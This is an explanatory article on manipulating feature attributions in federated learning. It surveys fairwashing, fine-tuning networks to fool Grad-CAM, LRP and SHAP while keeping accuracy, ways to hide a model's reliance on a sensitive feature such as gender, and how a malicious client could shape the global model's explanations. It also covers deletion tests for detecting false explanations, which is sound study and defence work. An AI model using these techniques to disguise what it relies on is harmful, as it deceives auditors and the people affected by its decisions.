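# Manipulation of Explanations in Federated Learning

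## Federated training and feature attributions

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model without showing each other their data. Each party, or *client*, trains on its own records and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into one *global model*. The method suits hospitals and banks, which are often not allowed to pool their records. Since nobody can look through the combined data, people often check such a model with *attributions*, which are scores for how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Attribution manipulation means deliberately changing those scores while leaving the model's accuracy roughly unchanged.

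In *A generalized heterogeneous federated model for identifying patients with postoperative progression*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025) used CT scans of 892 patients from four Chinese hospitals to train a classifier that predicts whether lung cancer will return or spread after surgery. They then laid heatmaps of the attribution scores over the scans of eight patients. Where the cancer had progressed, the bright areas were mainly on the tumour and the tissue around it, while in the other patients they were scattered, mostly over tissue with no lesion. The researchers could look at every scan and trained a comparison model on the pooled data. In a working federation nobody could see all the scans or pool them, so apart from accuracy figures, a hospital would have mostly the heatmaps to judge the model by.

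Rubak, Haghighat and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular*, used heatmaps the same way on dental X-rays. Eight dentists each labelled a batch of images, and each batch served as one client's data. The federated model's heatmaps clustered around the wisdom tooth and the canal beneath it, where a dentist would look, while several models trained on a single batch produced more diffuse ones. The team treated this only as supporting evidence and warned that a heatmap can look persuasive and still mislead.

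### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the standard recipe, federated averaging (FedAvg), with mobile phones in mind. One round goes like this:

1. The server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model weights, $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ makes one or more passes over its own data in small batches. For each batch $b$ it moves the weights a short step down the gradient of the loss: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
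3. The client sends back its new weights, $w_{t+1}^k$, and no data.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving more weight to clients with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

The sum runs over the clients that took part, $n_k$ is the number of training examples at client $k$, and $n$ is the total across those clients. After this averaging, the next round begins. Xu and colleagues needed a more complicated scheme for their main model, because the global model was a different kind of network from the ones the clients trained, but they also tried FedAvg for comparison. The largest hospital had 276 of the 518 training patients and so 53% of the weight, while the smallest had 60, or about 12%.

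Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not always give a usable model. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models trained on separate sets of 600 images. When the models had started from different random weights, the average performed badly. When they had started from the same weights, the average did better on the full training set than either model. For this reason, FedAvg restarts every client from the same $w_t$ each round. The server averages only the weights. The global model's attributions are generally not the average of the clients' attributions, so they have to be computed separately.

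Client data are *IID* (independent and identically distributed) when each client's share looks like a random draw from a common pool. Real client data rarely fit this description. A specialist cancer centre and a general hospital, for example, treat different patients and use different scanners. With non-IID data, each client's training pulls the weights towards its own cases. Researchers usually simulate the problem by dividing a public dataset unevenly among clients. *FedXCrop* (Saini and Manikandan, 2026) divided photographs of diseased leaves, in 38 classes, among five clients. In one of the most uneven splits, a client had examples of only 19 classes. Average accuracy was still 97.8%, compared with 98.8% for an even split.

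In plain averaging, one extreme contribution can shift the result a long way. *Robust aggregation* replaces the mean with a rule that is less sensitive to outliers. Suppose five equally weighted clients send the values 1, 2, 2, 3 and 40 for some parameter. The mean is 9.6. The coordinatewise median, which takes the middle value separately for each parameter, is 2. A trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest values before averaging gives about 2.3. But the 40 might come from an attacker or from an honest hospital with unusual patients, and these rules cannot distinguish between the two.

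*Secure aggregation* addresses a different risk, that model updates leak data. McMahan and colleagues point out that for a simple model of word counts, the non-zero entries in an update can reveal which words a user typed. Under secure aggregation, clients add random masks that cancel in the total. For example, if one client adds 17 to its number and another subtracts 17, the server gets the right sum without receiving either original number. Real protocols must also handle clients that drop out partway through. But because the server receives only a sum, it cannot take an ordinary median across clients or trace an anomaly in the total to the client that sent it.

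### Four kinds of attribution

A model gives class $c$ a score $f_c(x)$ on an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$, which might be the pixels of a scan or columns in a table, such as age and haemoglobin. An attribution is a list of scores, one per feature, for how much each feature contributed to $f_c(x)$. Each attribution method defines this contribution differently.

The simplest choice is the **input gradient**:

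$$a_i = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient for feature $i$ is how fast the class score would change if only that feature changed slightly. Gradients of deep networks tend to be noisy, so SmoothGrad averages them over several copies of the input, each with small random changes (Saini and Manikandan used 20 copies).

**Grad-CAM** produced the heatmaps on the lung scans and the dental X-rays. It usually works from the last convolutional layer of an image network, which outputs a stack of coarse grids $A^m$. Each grid records where in the image a learned pattern occurs.

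$$\alpha_m = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^m_{uv}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m \alpha_m A^m\Big)$$

Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight $\alpha_m$, the average gradient of the class score over the grid's $Z$ cells. It adds up the weighted grids, keeps only the positive part (the ReLU step), and stretches the result to the size of the image. In the leaf classifier, the grid is 7 by 7 and the image is 224 by 224, so each cell covers a patch 32 pixels across. The heatmaps are therefore blobs that cannot pick out a small spot on a leaf.

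**Integrated gradients** compares the input with a baseline $x'$, for example an all-black image:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \tau(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\tau$$

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient for each feature along the straight path from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, then multiplies it by the difference between the feature's input and baseline values. The scores sum to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, which a plain gradient does not guarantee. A different baseline can give different scores.

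**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. With $F$ the set of all features and $f(S)$ the model's output when only the features in $S$ are available, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

It is the average change in the output when feature $i$ is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. For example, suppose a model with two features, A and B, outputs 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.45. B adds 0.1 or 0.4, so its score is 0.25. The two scores sum to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9. *AdaFedXplain* (2026), a federated ransomware detector, applies this formula to its global model. A feature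 with a positive score pushes the prediction towards "ransomware", and one with a negative score pushes it towards "benign".

The number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature, so people often use the SHAP family of methods, some of which approximate Shapley values. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the software commonly fills the gaps from a set of background examples. Somebody has to supply those examples, which is awkward in federated learning because the data are meant to stay at each site. In *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Lopez-Ramos, Leiser and colleagues (2024) reviewed 37 studies from 2019 to April 2023 and found none that discussed computing SHAP with the background data spread over several sites.

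### Comparing two attributions

To say that an attribution has changed, one needs a measure of likeness. For heatmaps a common one is the structural similarity index, SSIM, which comes from image processing:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness in a small window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance between the two maps, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. The window slides across both maps, and the index is the average of the results. Identical maps score 1. The score can be misleadingly high for heatmaps that are dark nearly everywhere, because matching dark areas raise it even if the bright spots are in different places.

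*Top-k overlap* ignores everything except the leaders. Take the $k$ highest-scoring features in each attribution and ask what share they have in common. With invented scores for a lung cancer patient:

| Feature | Attribution A | Attribution B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tumour size | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Smoking history | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Age | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Sex | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Blood marker | 0.05 | 0.20 |

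The top three features in A are tumour size, smoking history and age. In B they are tumour size, age and the blood marker. The lists share two of three features, so the top-3 overlap is 2/3. The top-1 overlap is 1 and the top-2 overlap is 1/2, so an overlap figure means little without its $k$. Some researchers instead divide by the number of distinct features across both lists (intersection over union), which here gives 2/4.

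Saini and Manikandan compared the attributions of their federated leaf classifiers with those of a model trained on pooled images, using intersection over union on the top 20% of pixels. For Grad-CAM they got 0.44 to 0.46, which means the two selections shared a little over 60% of their pixels; two random selections of that size would share 20%. For SmoothGrad the share was closer to half. There was no attack, and the federated models' accuracies were within about 1.3 percentage points of the pooled model's. Such measurements used to be very rare. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues found one among their 37 studies, on predicting taxi journey times. In that study, the clients' own models ranked the variables differently, but the combined attributions matched those from central training.

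### Testing faithfulness

Two attributions can agree and both be wrong about the model. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model relies on, and the usual test is to change the input and measure how the prediction changes. A deletion test removes the top-ranked features first. If they mattered, the predicted probability should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an input with the information removed and restores the top-ranked features first, which should make the probability rise quickly. The score for each test is the area under the probability curve, where lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion.

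Saini and Manikandan ran deletion and insertion tests on 380 leaf images, changing 2% of the pixels at a time. Deletion replaced pixels with an average colour, and insertion restored the original pixels to a heavily blurred copy. On the centrally trained model, SmoothGrad had the better (lower) deletion score, 0.294 against 0.393 for Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM had the better (higher) insertion score, 0.783 against 0.759. The scores also depend on how easily patched or blurred images disrupt a particular model's predictions, so the researchers compared methods only within one model and did not use the scores to rank models. That caution seems right, and it also applies to using a deletion score alone to detect a manipulated model.

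They also ran a cruder check on 40 images, scrambling the model's final layer to see whether the heatmaps changed. The rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to 0.39 for Grad-CAM but only to 0.75 for SmoothGrad. Much of what SmoothGrad displayed was the leaf's texture and edges, which would be there whatever the classifier had learned.

### Where explanations come from in a federation

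Explanations can arise in three places, and the difference decides who has to trust whom.

**The server can explain the global model.** It has the model's weights, but it also needs input data, and it cannot access the clients' data. *FedMTFI* (Shadin, Cummings and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the server has a public dataset resembling the clients' data. The server averages the models within each group of similar devices, computes SHAP scores for each averaged model on the public data, and uses the scores in training a final model. If the public data do not resemble what the clients see, the scores describe the model's behaviour on the wrong cases.

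**A client can explain the model on its own data.** Trottet, Doenz and colleagues (2026), in *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings*, used past records of about 130,000 children's visits to 92 health facilities in Tanzania and Rwanda. Their importance score for a feature is the predicted probability of a diagnosis with the feature minus the probability without it, averaged over a facility's own test patients. At one facility with few positive cases, a model trained only on local data relied on neck stiffness and age to predict anaemia and malaria. The federated model relied on haemoglobin for anaemia and the malaria test for malaria, as a clinician would. A check like this uses real patient data without sending it outside the facility, but each facility learns only how the model behaves on its own patients.

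*XAI FL-IDS* (Gholamrezazadeh and Montazerolghaem, 2026) describes a federated system that detects network intrusions. Each of ten clients computes SHAP scores on its local test data, and the server computes them again on a global test set. The server sends every client the best-scoring client's model instead of averaging the clients' models, so the "global" explanation describes a model last trained by one client.

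**Clients can send explanation reports.** *An explainable data-local federated learning framework for intrusion detection in connected healthcare* (Almohammadi, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) describes an intrusion detector for hospital networks. Each of five simulated clients ranks the input features with the help of SHAP and sends the server only the ordered list of names. The server merges the lists into one set of features, and every client then trains on that set, so the reports shape the model as well as describe it. The server cannot recompute a client's ranking without that client's records. The method cut the inputs to about a third with no measurable loss in detection, though simpler rankings chose features just as well. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) has clients send scores as well as rankings, which the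 server combines with a median or trimmed mean.

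## Why models with equal accuracy can have different attributions

Take a dataset in which two features are always equal, $x_1 = x_2$. It could be a hospital table that lists every patient's temperature twice. Now compare two models:

$$f(x) = x_1, \qquad g(x) = -4x_1 + 5x_2$$

For a record with $x_1 = x_2 = 3$, $f$ outputs 3 and $g$ outputs $-12 + 15 = 3$. The outputs match on every other record too, so the two models have the same accuracy on these data. But the gradient of $f$ is $(1, 0)$, which suggests that only $x_1$ matters, while the gradient of $g$ is $(-4, 5)$, which suggests that $x_2$ matters most and that $x_1$ lowers the prediction. Integrated gradients from a baseline of $(0, 0)$ also gives different attributions, $(3, 0)$ for $f$ and $(-12, 15)$ for $g$, although both correctly sum to 3.

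The difference between the models is $g - f = 5(x_2 - x_1)$, which is zero on every record and non-zero wherever $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. At the point $(3, 0)$, $f$ outputs 3 and $g$ outputs $-12$, but no patient has those values. Accuracy constrains a model's outputs only where there are data. The gradient for $x_1$ measures how the output changes when $x_1$ changes and $x_2$ is fixed, but no two records in the table differ only in $x_1$.

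The model $f + \lambda(x_2 - x_1)$ has gradient $(1 - \lambda, \lambda)$, so varying $\lambda$ changes the attribution and can produce any pair of scores that sums to 1. The sum cannot change because it is the rate at which the output rises when both features rise together, and the data determine that rate.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a bank's loan model. The model uses gender (coded 1 for men and $-1$ for women) and income, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, so it discriminates heavily against women. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Since $0.4 \cdot \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times that expression to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and $-1000$ for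 taxes. Gender's share of the total weight (ignoring signs) drops from 90% to 0.06%.

The raw weight on gender is still 0.9. The trick works because people read attributions as relative scores. The bank could not have changed that weight this way, because nothing else in the table duplicates gender.

### How much of an attribution the data leave open

The same paper has a general theorem, for data on a curved surface and any number of features. It assumes that:

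- inputs have $D$ features, but the data lie on a smooth surface $S$ of much lower dimension $d$ (a closed surface that does not run into itself);
- the model $g$ is smooth and its derivatives are bounded;
- both the gradient of $g$ and the attacker's target attribution $h^t$ are rescaled so that every component lies between $-0.5$ and $0.5$.

Then for any target there is another model $\tilde g$ such that, at every point $x$ of $S$,

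$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(\nabla_i \tilde g(x) - h^t_i(x)\big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

The two models have the same training, validation and test loss, but the gradient of $\tilde g$ is close to the one the attacker chose. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Anders and colleagues approximated the surface around each image with 30 dimensions, which would make $d/D$ about 0.04.

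The proof is the two-feature example with more machinery:

1. Near any point of $S$, choose coordinates so that the first $d$ run along the surface and the other $D - d$ are zero on it. In the temperature table, $x_2 - x_1$ is a coordinate of this second type.
2. In that neighbourhood, define $G(x) = g(x_1, \dots, x_d) + \sum_{i>d} h^t_i\, x_i$. On the surface the sum vanishes, so $G = g$. The derivative of $G$ in each off-surface direction is $h^t_i$, as the attacker wanted.
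3. Blend the neighbourhoods together with smooth weights that sum to 1 everywhere. All the local versions have the same value on $S$, so the blending adds nothing to the derivatives there.
4. Count the error. The off-surface components match the target exactly. Each of the $d$ components along the surface can miss by at most 1, so the mean squared error is at most $d/D$.

The paper gives proofs for the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the class score backwards through the network. It gives no proof for Grad-CAM or Shapley values.

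The bound applies to error measured in the coordinates of step 1, which are generally not pixels, so a small $d/D$ does not always give an attacker much freedom over pixel attributions. Suppose an image has 100 pixels that always share one brightness, and the model's output rises with that brightness. Here $d/D$ is 0.01, but any model with the same outputs must have pixel gradients that sum to the same positive number, so an attacker cannot make every pixel count against the prediction. An attacker has a lot of freedom over pixel attributions only if the target attributions have only a small component along the directions in which the data vary.

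More importantly, the theorem proves only that $\tilde g$ exists. It does not establish whether a given network can represent $\tilde g$, whether ordinary training would find it, or how much accuracy an attacker would lose in training toward it. Real data also lie near a surface at best, and the two models can differ on inputs off that surface. Finally, the theorem assumes an attacker who chooses the whole model, whereas a federated client contributes one update to an average.

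Equal accuracy is a weaker constraint than the theorem's, since accuracy depends only on the predicted labels and not on the scores behind them. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that two binary classifiers can give the same label on every possible input and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. The proof starts with any bounded, continuous, piecewise differentiable function. It adds a constant that makes the function positive in each region where the original classifier predicts "yes", and subtracts one that makes it negative in each "no" region. The new classifier keeps the original labels, and because constants do not affect gradients, it has the gradients of the chosen function everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin band along the decision boundary.

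There is even some freedom left if every probability is fixed on every input. Classifiers usually compute a raw score, or *logit*, for each class and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Adding the same function $q(x)$ to every logit changes no probabilities, because the factor $e^{q(x)}$ cancels. But it changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla q(x)$, and $q$ can be any differentiable function. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) pointed out this problem, which affects most attributions because people usually compute them from the logits. Computing them from the probabilities instead avoids it, but the models in the temperature table would still have different attributions because their outputs differ away from the data.

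Models with similar accuracy can have different attributions even without an attacker. On a German credit dataset, Black and colleagues found that ordinary models with similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) gives a similar example, in which two models agreed on 94% of test predictions but often had quite different explanations for those shared predictions.

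### Fine-tuning a network towards a chosen heatmap

The first demonstration that training can reach such models came before the theorem. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, started from three networks, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, that could already sort the photographs of the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. They trained each one a little further on this loss:

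$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C(\mathcal{D}; w) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_F(\mathcal{D}_{\text{fool}}; w, w_0)$$

$\mathcal{L}_C$ is the usual classification loss on the training images $\mathcal{D}$. $\mathcal{L}_F$ is a penalty that shrinks as the heatmaps of the current model $w$ approach what the attacker wants. $w_0$ is the original model, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The heatmaps are differentiable functions of the weights, so gradient descent can shape them as it shapes predictions. The training was centralised, and the attacker had full control of the model.

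In what the team called *passive fooling*, the heatmap becomes uninformative. They tried three penalties:

- **Location:** the squared distance between the heatmap and a fixed mask, such as a frame around the edge of the picture.
- **Top-k:** the total score on the pixels that ranked in the top $k$% for the original model.
- **Centre-mass:** minus the distance between the heatmap's centre of mass and where it used to be, so that training pushes the two apart.

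*Active fooling* makes the heatmap highlight a specific wrong object. In one experiment, a model was trained on composite images of African elephants and fire engines so that its "elephant" heatmap resembled the original "fire engine" heatmap, and vice versa. The classification loss was still applied to normal ImageNet images.

To score the results, they counted an image as fooled if its heatmap came within a set distance of the target, or moved far enough from the original. They chose these thresholds empirically, so the exact percentages depend on a judgement call. For models trained to fool Grad-CAM, the success rates were:

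| Manipulation | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Top-k | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Centre-mass | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| Active, "elephant" heatmap | 1.0% | 76.0% | 4.0% |
| Active, "fire engine" heatmap | 70.0% | 87.5% | 0.0% |

The passive figures come from 10,000 validation images not used in fine-tuning, so the manipulation carried over to new images. The active figures come from 200 composites held out for testing.

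The original models' top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a model's top prediction is correct, ranged from 72.4% to 76.1%. Across the 24 manipulated models, half of which were built to fool LRP, accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points on average and by 3.1 at most. Someone could notice a drop like that by comparing a manipulated model with the original, but not from the manipulated model alone.

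Active fooling, which tries to make heatmaps highlight a particular wrong object, was much less reliable in these experiments than hiding the real evidence. On DenseNet121 it failed almost completely, whichever attribution method the team targeted, although some heatmaps spread partly onto the wrong object. On VGG19 it failed for the elephant when the team targeted Grad-CAM, but succeeded on about 95% of images for both classes when they targeted LRP.

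Anders and colleagues aimed to keep the model's output for each image roughly fixed, which is harder than preserving only its accuracy. Their loss was the squared difference between the old and new outputs plus $\gamma$ times the squared distance between the new attribution and a target picture of the number 42. They ran it on MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

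The 42 also appeared in the attributions for test images, with an SSIM of around 0.8 between the attributions and the target. Accuracy fell by less than 0.25 points on the first two datasets and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10. Training can therefore get close to the models in the theorem, at least for small images and an attacker who controls everything. The paper also proposes a defence that keeps only the part of an attribution that lies along the data surface. Heo's team found SmoothGrad much harder to manipulate than a plain gradient.

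Later researchers extended the idea to other kinds of explanation. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys over 50 papers, including an attack by Slack and colleagues on SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs around one input. Both methods query the model on artificial inputs, made by altering or mixing features, and many of these look nothing like real data. The attacker trains a detector to recognise such inputs, so that the deployed model can make unbiased predictions on them while making biased predictions about real people. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, traces this attack to the same use of unrealistic inputs.

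Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, studied the internal parts of image networks rather than attributions. They fine-tuned models to completely change the pictures people use to interpret individual units. This left the *circuits*, small subnetworks that researchers extract to explain a unit, fairly intact, so they designed a second attack that changed those too. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports targeted manipulation of explanation maps for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, again while preserving the predictions.

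### False explanation or changed reasoning

When an attribution changes but accuracy does not, the model may now rely on different features, in which case the new attribution is right. It may also still rely on the same features, in which case the new attribution is false.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained a network on two classes of 5-by-5-pixel images. In the first class, the four corners always had the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row always had three different colours. In the second class, neither was true. A model could therefore classify every image using only the corners or only the top row. Trained normally, the network learned the corner rule every time. When the team penalised large gradients at the corners, the network learned the top-row rule instead. The attributions changed because the network was using a different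 rule, not because anyone had made them deceptive.

The clinic models from Tanzania and Rwanda were a similar case: the attributions changed because the federated model had learned to use better evidence.

A deletion test can often tell the two cases apart, provided one still has the original model's heatmap. Take the manipulated model and delete pixels twice, first in the order given by the original heatmap and then in the order given by the new one:

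| Pixels deleted from the manipulated model | If the new explanation is false | If the reasoning has changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-ranked in the original heatmap | Score falls quickly | Score falls more slowly |
| Top-ranked in the new heatmap | Score falls slowly | Score falls quickly |

Heo and colleagues ran this test on a DenseNet121 with a top-k manipulation of Grad-CAM, averaging the results over 10,000 images. When they deleted pixels in the original order, the manipulated model's curve was almost identical to the original model's. When they used the new order, both models' scores fell more slowly than when they deleted pixels at random. So the manipulated network still relied on roughly the same parts of the picture, and its heatmap was worse than random selection at identifying them. This is good evidence of a false explanation, though only for one network and one manipulation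 out of 24.

Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that pixel-deletion tests measure the change in probability or accuracy rather than in the logit. Suppose an attacker uses their softmax trick, adding the same function $q$ of the background pixels to every logit so that the heatmap highlights the background. Deleting the background then lowers the logit, so a test based on logits would wrongly support the heatmap. The probabilities do not depend on $q$, so a test based on them would reveal that the heatmap is false.

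Negative scores can also mislead. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) examines a related test that removes the top-ranked pixels and then retrains the model. Integrated gradients often gave negative scores to pixels on the object itself. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first left those pixels in place, and they contained enough information to distort the result.

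It is harder to decide what "relies on" should mean. At $(3, 3)$ in the temperature table, setting $x_2$ to zero leaves $f$ at 3 but changes $g$ to $-12$. By this deletion test, $g$ does use $x_2$, its attribution is correct, and the two models compute their outputs differently. The same test would support the bank's explanation, because the new formula responds very strongly to income or taxes when either changes alone, even though no applicant can change one without the other. Among applicants who could exist, switching gender moves the score by 1.8, while going from the lowest income to the highest, with taxes changing accordingly, moves it by at most 0.1 (the example scales income from 0 to 1). These are the changes that matter for checking how the bank treats people, and by that standard the explanation is false.

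Deletion tests on images have the same problem, since a photograph with grey patches is not a natural photograph either. An attacker who knew which patches the tester would use could also train the model to respond to the patched images in a chosen way.

### A hard case: penalising one feature

Two teams used nearly the same penalty and reached opposite conclusions about what it did. Ross and colleagues wanted to stop models from using misleading features. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, wanted to show that a model could go on using a sensitive feature in secret. The two penalties, added to the normal classification loss, were

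$$\lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log p_{nk}\Big)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}}\Big|$$

In the first, Ross's, $A_{nd}$ is 1 where feature $d$ should not matter for training example $n$ and 0 elsewhere. In Dimanov's, $j$ is the feature to hide and $L$ is the classification loss. Both shrink the gradient for chosen features at the training points.

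Ross's main test used a version of MNIST with a small grey square in one corner of each image. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test, so it had clearly relied on the square. With the penalty on the squares, test accuracy recovered to about 96%, the level of a network trained on normal MNIST. If the penalty had only hidden the network's reliance on the squares, test accuracy would have stayed low, so the network's reasoning had changed.

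Dimanov's team fine-tuned networks on four tables of personal data to hide gender, age, race or marital status from explanations. On census records, integrated gradients ranked gender among the five most important features for about 4,500 people in the training set before the attack and about 5 after it. Its ranking fell under all six attribution methods they tried, including LIME and a SHAP approximation. Test accuracy dropped by 2 to 6 points.

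To check whether the manipulated networks had stopped using the feature, the team trained other networks with that feature held constant. These performed noticeably worse than the manipulated ones. The team concluded that the manipulated networks still used the feature and that the manipulation had only flattened their slopes around the data points.

A model's output can depend on gender even when a plain gradient gives gender a score of zero for everybody. For example, if gender is coded as $s = 0$ or $s = 1$ and the output depends on it through $3s^2 - 2s^3$, the slope is $6s - 6s^2$, which is zero at both values. The output still rises from 0 to 1, but all of the change happens at values of $s$ between 0 and 1, which no person has.

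But flat slopes cannot fully explain the lower scores. On that same curve, integrated gradients with a baseline of $s = 0$ would give a person with $s = 1$ the full score of 1, and a Shapley calculation with both genders in its background data would also detect the difference. Since those scores fell too, the networks probably depended less on the feature after the attack. Other results in the paper fit this reading. The attack changed between 7% and 19% of test predictions, depending on the dataset and the feature, and plots of the average output at each value of the hidden feature sometimes looked quite different afterward. The comparison with constant-feature networks is good evidence that the attacked networks still used the feature, but it does not measure how much.

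Ross's result is easier to interpret because randomising the squares tested the model's behaviour directly. The equivalent for a loan model would be to switch the recorded gender of each applicant, leave everything else alone, and count how many decisions change. This test would still miss a model that infers gender from another column, such as a marital status of "husband" or "wife".

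## What a malicious participant can change

A client in a federation can change the global model only through the messages it sends to the server. To manipulate attributions, it has to solve an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{m_1,\dots,m_T}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D\big(A(\tilde w_T, x),\, A(w_T, x)\big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{acc}(w_T) - \mathrm{acc}(\tilde w_T) \le \delta$$

Here $m_t$ is the attacker's message in round $t$. After $T$ rounds, the global model has weights $\tilde w_T$, and it would have had weights $w_T$ if the attacker had behaved honestly. $A(w,x)$ is the attribution for input $x$, and $D$ measures the difference between two attributions, for example 1 minus their top-k overlap. The average is over the inputs that people will want explained, and $\delta$ is the largest loss of accuracy the attacker will accept. An attacker who wants to produce a particular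 false attribution would instead minimise the distance between $A(\tilde w_T, x)$ and that attribution.

Wasif and colleagues use a version of this for federations whose clients send explanation reports. Their attacker, again with a limit on lost accuracy, maximises a weighted sum of the average share of top-k features replaced and the rise in explanation drift. They measure drift as the average distance between each client's attributions and the federation's combined attributions. An attack that changed every client's attributions in the same way would raise the share of replaced features but not the drift.

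Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, study attacks on scores for how much each client contributed rather than on explanations, but their constraints are useful here too. They limit how much accuracy can rise or fall. They also limit the length of the attacker's update and its distance from honest updates, so that it does not stand out.

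The definition compares attributions only with other attributions, so it counts a client as manipulating them whether the client changes which features the model relies on or makes a heatmap misrepresent those features.

### Three meanings of "accuracy preserved"

A manipulated model can have the same test accuracy as the original, or give the same label to every input, or give the same output scores to every input. Each condition is stricter than the one before. Take four patients and a model that diagnoses illness when its score is above 0.5:

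| Patient | Truth | Original | Same accuracy | Same labels | Same scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ill | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Ill | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Well | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Well | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Each of the four models is right about three patients. The original is wrong about patient 2, while the "same accuracy" model is wrong about patient 1. The "same labels" model makes the same mistake as the original, but a hospital that refers everyone with a score above 0.8 to a specialist would no longer refer patient 1. The "same scores" model gives these patients the same scores as the original, but its attributions can still differ, as they did for the two temperature models.

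The gap between the conditions can be large. Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so two models with accuracy $a$ can disagree on up to $2(1-a)$ of inputs. At 95% accuracy, that is one patient in ten. In Dimanov's experiments, more predictions changed than the drop in accuracy alone would suggest.

A federated server can usually check only the model's accuracy. It cannot compare the model's labels or scores with those of a model trained without the attacker, because it does not have such a model.

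### Points of access

**Local training data.** A client can alter its own records and then follow the normal training procedure. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2025) describes an attack that does this by skewing the colours of training images. The attacker doesn't need special access to the training software, but must find a change to the data that will shift the attributions. The server receives only the resulting update, which comes from real training.

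Adding mislabelled training data can be a weak attack. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tried to make a global model mislabel one chosen image. Each of the ten clients had about 6,000 pictures of clothing. Adding 1,000 mislabelled copies of the image to one client's data did not change the global model's answer, because averaging diluted that client's update.

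A malicious client can also ignore the training procedure and send whatever weights it likes as its model update. To change attributions this way, it needs the current global weights, which the server already sends it, and some realistic inputs to compute attributions on. Knowing which attribution method people will use also helps. The attacker does not need the other clients' data. Under plain averaging, an attacker that takes part in every round and knows its own weight in the average can work out the other clients' combined update from the previous round by subtracting its own contribution from the change in the global model.

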